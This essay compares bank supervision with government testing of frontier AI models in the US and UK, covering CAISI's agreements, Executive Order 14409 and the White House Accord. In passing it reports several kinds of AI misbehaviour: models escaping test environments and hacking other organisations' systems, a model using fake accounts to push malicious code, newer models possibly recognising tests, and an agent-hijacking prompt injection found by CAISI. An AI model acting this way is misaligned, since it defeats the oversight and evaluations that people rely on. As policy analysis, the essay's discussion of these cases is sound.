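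Restricting job moves also doesn't end friendships between people at the regulator and the firm. American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* mentions a former Goldman employee who admitted illegally obtaining confidential documents from a friend at the New York Fed.

Amit Seru, one of the economists who studied regulators' careers, told PBS that closing the revolving door completely would be devastating for agencies that need talent. A limited bar probably does less harm, at least in banking, where an examiner has thousands of other possible employers. A similar one-year bar would leave an AI tester who had examined models from every US frontier developer with almost nowhere to work. This would make it much harder to recruit testers unless the government paid them for that year.

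Another safeguard is to take the decision away from the people on site. At the largest firms, the resident team recommends a rating, and a committee of senior officials from Washington and several Reserve Banks approves it. The GAO thinks this makes decisions more accountable and harder for a bank to influence. A bank that has won over the resident team still has to persuade the committee. But each extra committee can also soften or delay a finding in the search for agreement, which Beim had criticised.

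Written records can ease that trade-off. In 2019 the GAO reported that OCC examination teams did not have to document the internal discussions behind important decisions, and that they had to delete drafts of key documents. A reviewer could see what the agency told a bank but not what an examiner had wanted to tell it. The OCC argued that keeping early drafts "serves little purpose" and that clutter makes important records harder to find, according to American Banker's *OCC needs better processes for avoiding regulatory capture*.

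The OCC agreed with only one of the GAO's nine recommendations at the time but had carried out seven by 2023. Its examiners now have to write down why a proposed matter requiring attention (MRA) didn't reach the final letter. This requirement is close to what Segarra offered Silva, and it seems the most useful of the safeguards. Superiors can still overrule an examiner, but they have to record a reason that an inspector general can read later.

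Two of the recommendations were still open in the latest updates. The OCC refused to track its examiners' informal suggestions to banks, saying that banks don't have to act on them. Tracking them matters more since the OCC narrowed its definition of an MRA in 2026, because examiners can now raise more problems as suggestions. The OCC also had not started checking examiners for conflicts of interest when assigning them to a bank.

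The GAO lists all six of its 2017 recommendations to the Federal Reserve as implemented. They concerned manuals, databases and reviews, so implementing them doesn't prove that examiners are freer to disagree. Mondaq's *GAO Recommends Enhancements to FDIC Risk Supervision* reports that the FDIC lacked a process for deciding when to review departing examiners' working papers. Such reviews could show whether an examiner had been lenient with a future employer.

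The most drastic proposal is to move resident examiners out of the banks. They would still visit and demand records, but they would no longer work in the same building as the people they examine. Bloomberg News reported that the first Trump administration abandoned a plan to reduce banks' influence over in-house examiners.

None of the studies compares resident examiners with visiting ones, so the case for moving resident examiners out of the firm rests mainly on what Beim's interviewees told him. Supporters of resident examiners can argue that people on site hear about problems sooner and can see how a manager reacts. Goldman gave the New York Fed two days' notice of the Santander deal, and a team across town might have taken longer to understand it. But the resident team didn't stop or change the deal, and its members worried about seeming too critical.

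The most sensible arrangement may be for a small team on site to gather information and a separate group elsewhere to decide what it means. The same division would suit AI testing, where evaluators such as the non-profit METR have begun working inside developers' offices. The people on site would still choose what to pass on, however, so the second group would need its own access to the records.

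## The Commerce Department's testing agreements with AI developers, 2024 to 2026

The Commerce Department's AI testers see an unreleased model only because its developer has agreed to show it to them, whereas bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records even when their superiors overrule them. Five companies have signed such agreements with the department since 2024. The government has announced all five agreements but has not published the text of any.

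### From two agreements to five

CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. It would also work with each company to research ways to measure and reduce risks, and with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

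NIST said the tests built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and on promises developers made to his administration. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February (Insurance Journal, 2025). In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI and shifted its focus to national security risks. Its mission now also included preventing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, according to The Verge.

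The memoranda remained in place through these changes, and by May 2026 the department had renegotiated both. NIST attributes the new terms to directives from Lutnick and to the administration's AI Action Plan, but has not explained what those terms are. A spokesperson told Axios only that the partnerships "reflect updated MOUs".

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced further agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website. Visitors got an error message and later a redirect to CAISI's pages, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Neither the department nor the White House immediately answered questions about the deletion. NIST had also sent the announcement out as an email bulletin, so the deletion hid little. Two people familiar with CAISI's work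 said in July that the testing was continuing, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### Which terms are public

The official announcements describe what the agreements make possible, but give almost nothing that a developer has to do.

| Subject | Public | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | CAISI can test models before and after release | Whether a developer must offer every major model, including those it keeps for its own use |
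| Time | Nothing | How many days testers get before release |
| Depth of access | Developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed | Whether they have to, and whether testers may see weights or internal documents |
| Who takes part | Evaluators from across government may join, and testing can take place in classified settings | Who receives the results, and whether a developer can object |
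| Publication | Nothing | Whether a developer can edit or block a report |
| Findings | The agreements support "voluntary product improvements" | Whether a developer has to reply to a finding |
| Ending the agreement | Nothing | How much notice either side must give |

The missing terms on publication matter most for judging the testers, because if developers can block a report, the only evaluations published will be those the developers found acceptable.

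Governments can publish memoranda of this kind. The Department of Energy (2024) released its memorandum with the Commerce Department on visits, exchanges of information and joint research on AI. That memorandum involved no private company's secrets, but the Commerce Department could black out the commercial details of its agreements with developers and still show how many days testers get and who controls publication.

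NIST has disclosed more about the other agencies involved. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), through which experts from across government give feedback on evaluations. They may have knowledge that CAISI's small staff lacks. For example, a weapons scientist with a security clearance can tell whether a model's answer about a bomb is correct. But CAISI may then be unable to show its evidence to a developer whose staff have no clearance, which makes it harder for the developer to contest the finding or fix the problem.

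### The legal footing

Congress gave NIST its role in AI through a 2020 law that added section 278h-1 to title 15 (U.S. Code, 2024). Under that section, NIST must advance standards, guidelines and methods for AI, and may support research on measurement. This allows its scientists to test a model if the developer wants them to, but doesn't oblige any developer to take part. No statute spells out CAISI's duties, according to Transformer, so the department can redefine them.

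A federal laboratory can also sign a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, under 15 U.S.C. § 3710a. The laboratory contributes staff, equipment or other resources, but no money, to specified research, and its partner contributes its own resources. Joint work on testing a model could fit that description. CAISI used a CRADA for its work with OpenMined, a software non-profit, according to NIST's *Announcement*. Officials have called the developers' agreements memoranda of understanding, or just agreements, which suggests that they aren't CRADAs. Only the text could settle whether they are, because a memorandum can accompany a more detailed contract.

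The difference affects how long the results can stay secret. Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government "obtained from a person", which includes a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. A developer's design documents would easily qualify.

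Exemption 4 may not cover CAISI's own test scores, because its staff produced them. Courts have generally refused to apply the exemption to information an agency generated itself, unless releasing it would reveal what the company had supplied. Under a CRADA, however, the laboratory can withhold commercially sensitive results of the joint research for up to five years. Someone requesting CAISI's scores would therefore have a better chance of getting them if the agreements are ordinary memoranda.

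CAISI could still refuse on other grounds. Exemption 1 covers classified material, and exemption 5 covers many internal drafts and recommendations. The Trade Secrets Act, the criminal law on leaks that also binds bank examiners, covers a company's "processes" and "operations", so a cautious official would probably ask the developer before publishing anything specific. But none of these laws clearly stops CAISI from publishing a general conclusion, such as that a model's safeguards are weak.

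### What CAISI cannot do

CAISI has no power to issue a subpoena, question a developer's staff under oath, demand a document or delay a release. It also cannot penalize a company that withdraws from its agreement. Transformer reports that nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to CAISI.

Bank examiners rarely use their subpoenas, because a bank that refused to cooperate would suffer too much in other ways. AI developers also have reasons to stay on good terms with the government. In 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

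But CAISI had only a marginal role in those decisions. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and that CAISI's director received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. The outcome depended much more on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. In bank supervision, an examiner's finding is normally the basis for enforcement. Here the government took severe action, but its own testers' findings seem to have counted for little, so a developer had more reason to lobby the White House than to satisfy CAISI.

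### What the tests have changed

NIST's total of more than 40 evaluations includes tests done before and after models were released, and NIST has not given separate figures. Only a few of the evaluations are public. In December 2024, for example, the American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model, about two weeks after OpenAI had released it. The model solved 45 per cent of the American institute's cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35 per cent for the best of the other models in the comparison.

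ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, can use a computer on someone's behalf, visiting websites and filling in forms. OpenAI gave CAISI staff early access so they could learn how the system worked, and they then tested the released version by attacking it.

According to OpenAI's account, published that September, CAISI found two new security flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the product's other defences made these flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI got past the defences by combining the flaws with "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent obeys them. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

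This is good evidence that voluntary testing can work. The company's own engineers had misjudged the danger, and outsiders with a different mix of skills corrected them. But the repair was quick, plainly in OpenAI's interest, and made after the launch, so the case doesn't show what a developer would do if a finding meant delaying a profitable product by three months.

CAISI also left it to the companies to report what happened. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that both companies improved their security after the tests, but refers readers to their blogs for the details.

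Transformer judges CAISI less favorably, based on more recent models. OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. These lists may understate CAISI's contribution, since it often works jointly with the British institute and can test in classified settings. It is still a poor record for a U.S. government body, given that all these developers are American.

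### The halt to published reports

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put a new executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal article relayed by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order, Executive Order 14409, set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities.

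Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected within weeks. In a letter to two White House officials, Budd (2026) supported the administration's security aims but asked it to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned businesses about insecure products.

The halt was partial. In July CAISI and the British institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers reported that its safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development" (quoted in Khanna 2026). But Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda and censorship in models from China, although the administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to study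 the subject and publish as appropriate.

The need to keep attack methods secret hardly justifies withholding even short conclusions about American models. CAISI had already published the most detail about Chinese models, whose developers have no testing agreement with it. The pause made the imbalance worse, leaving Americans better informed about faults in foreign models than in the domestic ones their government tests.

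In his letter of 13 August, Khanna also asked Lutnick to justify the changes of director and the removal of information about the testing agreements, and to reply by 1 September. Earlier that month a group of Democratic senators had asked the White House to explain how it assesses frontier models and limits access to them, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity* (2026). The recipients are not required to answer any of these letters. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

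### Two directors in four months

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, was CAISI's director for four days in April 2026. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still onboarding, and that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. But according to the Washington Post, as relayed by MeriTalk, officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic.

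A director who has just left Anthropic has a conflict of interest when CAISI tests Anthropic's models. Bank supervisors handle such conflicts by keeping the person away from the former employer, and the department could have done the same with Burns. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which is a different concern from the risk that he would be too lenient with the company. If that account is right, a developer's political standing affected who would lead the government's testers.

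His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, according to MeriTalk. Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. The department gave no reason, Quartz (2026) reported, but an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had been temporary from the start. Khanna's letter cites reporting that the White House ousted both Burns and Fall, but there is much less public evidence for this in Fall's case.

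Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

CAISI's director lacks even the limited protection from dismissal that the head of the OCC has. Frequent changes of director can also weaken testing, even if no one interferes in a test, because a temporary director is in a weak position to insist that a developer hand over a model earlier or respond to an awkward finding.

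### Closer to the White House

In autumn 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump had ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

A more important change concerned whom the centre's staff answer to. On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months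 earlier to help manage the centre, which would have been in about April, the month Burns lost his job.

In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics told the AP they feared the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or have findings changed or toned down to please the industry.

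No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding, but interference would be hard to detect. An informal arrangement may leave no record of who asked for what, and because publication has halted, outsiders have no published findings to compare with what the testers remember.

### Whether closeness brings weight and money

Supporters of the new arrangement reply that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

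The argument about prominence has some merit, because an accurate finding is of little use if the officials deciding what to do about a model never consider it. CAISI had little influence over the decisions on Mythos and GPT-5.6 partly because other people had better access to the president.

The argument about money is weaker so far. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. Transformer puts its funds for 2026 at about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Kratsios told a House hearing in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). He may have been helping to manage the centre since April, but its annual allocation had not risen by November. Congress sets that figure, and one of the bills that would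 establish the centre in law would raise its funding to only $20 million.

OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may want competent testers, and it may also prefer the centre, which cannot compel it to do anything, to a regulator that could. The centre depends on developers for voluntary access, which gives it a reason to keep them happy. It has a second reason because Lutnick has designated it the industry's main point of contact in government for AI testing.

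A tester can advise the White House without taking instructions from it on individual findings. Congress could protect the centre's findings with a rule like the one that keeps the Treasury secretary out of the OCC's individual cases. Even without a new law, the centre's staff could record each finding before sending it to the White House and keep the original where the Commerce Department's inspector general can read it. Officials would still get the information quickly, and anyone who pressed for a softer version would know the original existed.

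## Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished testing framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a second route for the government to access frontier AI models before release. The Commerce Department kept its agreements with developers, but the order gave the main decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. Officials finished the detailed rules two months later, showed them to selected companies and have refused to publish them.

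### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Defense Department 60 days to design the scheme. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, includes the NSA.

Clause (a) directs them to build a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached it, after consulting officials including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The list of officials to consult does not include the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Because the benchmark covers only cyber skills, a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen might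 fall below the threshold.

The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may therefore not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria. Clause (b) partly reduces the uncertainty for developers by letting them ask about a model still under development.

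Clause (b) also lets a developer give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", meaning selected organisations that get it early, such as operators of critical infrastructure. These partners get the model before the public does, but many reports, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), describe the period as 30 days before public release. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026 and to everyone on 9 July. With a similar gap, the government could have a model for more than six weeks before the public did, though partners would also have it for about the last two weeks.

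Thirty days is also a maximum. It amounts to about 21 working days, roughly the minimum that the European Union's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. A leaked earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* mentions that Trump did not sign that version, although technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the ceremony. Ninety days would have given testers time to find faults and then check the developer's repairs.

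The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves the details to the framework. The limits on use may matter most, because the NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, and a model that finds unknown software flaws would help with both. A developer would want to know whether the agency may keep the flaws it finds during a test for its own operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also raises the risk that a government store of sensitive details about models could attract hackers.

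Under the last part of clause (b), developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order gives no criteria for the choice, though being chosen could be worth a lot of money. A security company with a month's head start on a powerful model can find and fix flaws that its rivals don't yet know about.

Clause (c) prevents anyone from reading section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws, so the order does not ban licensing altogether. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer therefore could not sue under the order if the government kept its model for 40 days or the NSA's director made a plainly mistaken designation.

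Section 3 doesn't cover what happens after a test. The government doesn't have to give the developer a list of faults, and the developer doesn't have to fix any or delay the release. A bank's managers, by contrast, must at least respond when examiners issue a matter requiring attention (MRA).

### What is known about the August framework

The framework is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026. The government disclosed the title and length in a lawsuit, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said only that the work was "complete by the deadline".

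On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies that attended agreed to the arrangement. It is unclear how much they had contributed to the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but people familiar with the plans told the news site Semafor that the same companies had yet to see the details.

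Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people briefed at those meetings, who spoke to Axios. They said a model is covered if it is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Various officials take part in the review, and no single office runs it.

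Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. This makes it more likely that the government tests what customers will get, but it leaves less time to fix problems.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is odd from a safety point of view, because a developer can withdraw a closed model after discovering a problem but can't recall an open one. There is a commercial argument for the exclusion. Chinese developers release strong open models without waiting for the NSA, so a delay would disadvantage only their American competitors. But the exclusion leaves the US government with no agreed way to test an American open model before release, when testing could still prevent harm.

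Companies that officials didn't invite would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Allied governments know little more. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked whether the framework stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

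### The fight over publication

On 9 September, 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity on the right and the Center for American Progress on the left. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the framework's standards and requirements and how the process works. They warned that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies and lead to regulatory capture. They also argued that Congress needs the text to write its own law.

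The non-profit group Protect Democracy asked four agencies for records under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued them on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group wanted the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the legal basis. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but on 30 October the government declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages.

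The government's list of withheld records includes 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners it had cleared for early access to a covered model. The government took the names from confidential customer lists that it had received for national security purposes, so it appears to be choosing the partners from among the developers' own customers. The messages begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were approving individual customers before they had finished writing the rules.

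The government mainly argues that disclosure could gravely damage national security. This argument is convincing for the benchmark, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well on them, or to score just below the threshold and avoid review. A hostile government could also learn which kinds of attack the NSA fears most. The names of trusted partners deserve some protection too, because a thief who wanted an unreleased model would know whom to target.

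These reasons don't justify hiding how many days the government gets, who sees the results or how a developer can object. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the order calls for classifying only the benchmark, and Constantin reported in August that the framework was not classified. Yet in October the government withheld the entire framework, in part under exemption 1, which covers only properly classified material. Either the August report was wrong or officials classified the framework later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims by early November.

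Bank supervision shows that the rules for an examination can be public while its findings stay secret. An examiner's report on a bank is secret, but the statutes, the rating scale and the OCC's handbooks are public. A bank's managers can read in advance what an examiner may demand, and a legislator can check whether the examiner's powers are too weak. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

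### How voluntary is it?

A developer can legally refuse to take part, and the order sets no penalty for refusing. The administration would need authority from Congress to make the scheme compulsory, and Just Security expects courts to quickly block any attempt without it.

But the government has other ways to hurt a developer. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the directive as a ban on foreigners using Fable. The directive led to the suspension of both models worldwide. Mythos was at first restored only to an undisclosed set of trusted partners, and the bureau lifted the controls on 30 June.

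The legal basis was doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the export rules a "strained fit" and notes that the administration had itself repealed the rule that would have created a category for model weights. But the company had 90 minutes to comply, too little time to wait for a court ruling. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the decision apparently followed a report from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards, and was not based on a formal test or an agreed threshold.

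On 24 June the White House publicly urged Meta to submit its models for review (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Two days later OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to a few partners and said the government had asked it to. The administration approved a wider release on 8 July.

People who disagree about much else in AI policy have concluded from these events that the framework is not really voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order set up an involuntary preapproval system. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only", though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

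Anthropic had been giving government testers early access since 2024, so the evidence doesn't quite show that the government punishes developers for refusing tests. Developers may find Anthropic's case more worrying than punishment for refusal, because cooperation didn't protect the company and nobody outside the government can say what would have.

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War makes the government's motives harder to judge. Since February 2026 the department has been trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk", which Allen describes as retaliation for Anthropic's limits on how its technology could be used. The Center for American Progress connects the dispute to access, arguing that OpenAI had learned from Anthropic's experience when it signed its own defence contract and when it agreed to restrict GPT-5.6. This is a plausible inference about OpenAI's motives.

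The NSA belongs to the department that is fighting Anthropic, and the NSA's director will decide whether Anthropic's next model is a covered frontier model. The department is also a major customer. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. So a developer that refuses to share a model with the NSA is refusing part of an organisation that may be about to buy that model.

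Developers can also come under pressure to take part without being threatened. Ropes & Gray expects that if most developers join, taking part will become the standard of care. A company that stayed out might then have trouble justifying that choice to customers or, after an accident, to a court.

Bank supervisors can also back their informal requests with legal remedies, but Congress wrote those remedies for banking, and a bank can read them, ask for a hearing and often go to court. The pressure on AI developers comes from export controls and defence contracts, which Congress created for other purposes, so a developer can't tell how far it may disagree with an official before it faces consequences. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.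 Such a law would be formally more coercive than the order, but it might leave developers freer to dispute a finding.

### One agency that sets the standard and applies it

The NSA helps write the benchmark, and its director then decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that this leaves no outside expert to catch a mistake. If the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and the error might be discovered only after someone used the model.

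Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These organisations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government but are not part of it. They already have secure facilities and experience of AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud computing services that outside assessors have checked. Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

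Liu's proposal deals well with one of the two threats to independence, the influence of AI companies, because a research centre that depends on defence contracts has little reason to please OpenAI. But the Defense Department would choose the assessors, which gives the centre good reason to please the department. Liu counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies doing the benchmarking as an advantage, yet a centre that repeatedly told the NSA its benchmark was wrong might worry about its next contract. Sending the centre's assessment to the department's inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees at the same time as to the NSA would help, because officials could not then suppress it.

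It is also fairly normal for one agency to write and apply a standard. The OCC writes rules for national banks and sends its own examiners to enforce them. This is tolerable in banking because the public can comment on the rules before they take effect and a bank can challenge them in court. The NSA's benchmark has to stay secret, which removes those checks, so a substitute for them is more necessary here than in banking. Liu's assessors would add some delay, and the 30-day limit leaves little room for it unless they check the benchmark before a model arrives.

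### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for developers to check themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the Commerce Department, is not among the signatories.

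Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
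3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that repairs happen.

The warning about hacking came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had gone beyond their test environments and, in some cases, broken into other organisations' systems.

This structure resembles that of large banks, which also have internal auditors and a board accountable for fixing problems. The accord fills a gap in government testing, which does not require anyone to tell a developer's directors about a finding. It also covers training, which a review just before release mostly misses.

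The accord has no examiner. It creates no regulatory requirements, names no agency to receive the auditors' reports and sets no penalty for a company that ignores them. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves room for Congress or regulators to turn the measures into law one day. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

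Silicon Valley Bank had internal auditors and a board too, but federal examiners found in 2022 that both were falling short. Under the accord, the outside auditor would have to discover such a failure, and the company could choose that auditor and set the terms. Private evaluators such as METR were already assessing developers' models and safety work before the accord was signed. If one of them reports that a model is unsafe and the board committee disagrees, the accord gives nobody else the power to decide.

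## The UK AI Security Institute: access without a statute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested unreleased American models since early 2024 without any legal right to see them. Leading developers agreed to such tests at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and AISI has relied on their goodwill since. In autumn 2026 it missed at least one major model after the White House asked American developers to let US agencies test first.

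### A unit inside a ministry

AISI developed inside Britain's technology department and has no Act of Parliament behind it, so ministers can rename, move or close it without Parliament's approval. They changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" in 2025. The following year the prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the technology department. Koopman (2026) reported on 11 September, in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, that parts of the department had still not been assigned a place elsewhere in government. American bank examiners are more secure, because only Congress can abolish an agency such as the OCC.

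The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said AISI's tests would inform the country's rules for AI. Britain still has no law on the safety of frontier models, and AISI is not a regulator.

The institute is well funded and has unusually good staff for a government body. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's, and in October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical people into government. Several other countries' institutes use the UK institute's open-source testing software, Inspect.

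This expertise is AISI's main source of bargaining power, because a developer that shares a model gets back a list of weaknesses its own engineers may have missed.

The Treasury's announcement also included a new state biosecurity laboratory, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory is separate from AISI, and no public evidence suggests that the credits have affected AISI's tests. But the ministers who control AISI's budget now have another reason to stay on good terms with two of the companies it tests.

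### What AISI sees and what it publishes

Much of the public information about AISI's access comes from developers' own accounts, such as Anthropic's description of the models and safeguard details it shared. These accounts describe the access a developer chose to give, not the minimum that AISI can expect.

AISI's test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 shows that an AI developer and a tester can agree on a result but disagree about its cause. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during the test, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. Newer models behaved better, but the two disagreed about whether this was because training had improved or because the newer models had detected that they were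 being tested.

If better training explains the better result, Anthropic has at least partly fixed the fault. If the models recognised the test, the result would be false reassurance, because they might still behave badly with customers. Anthropic does not have to satisfy AISI about this, whereas a bank that disputed a serious finding would still have to satisfy its examiner.

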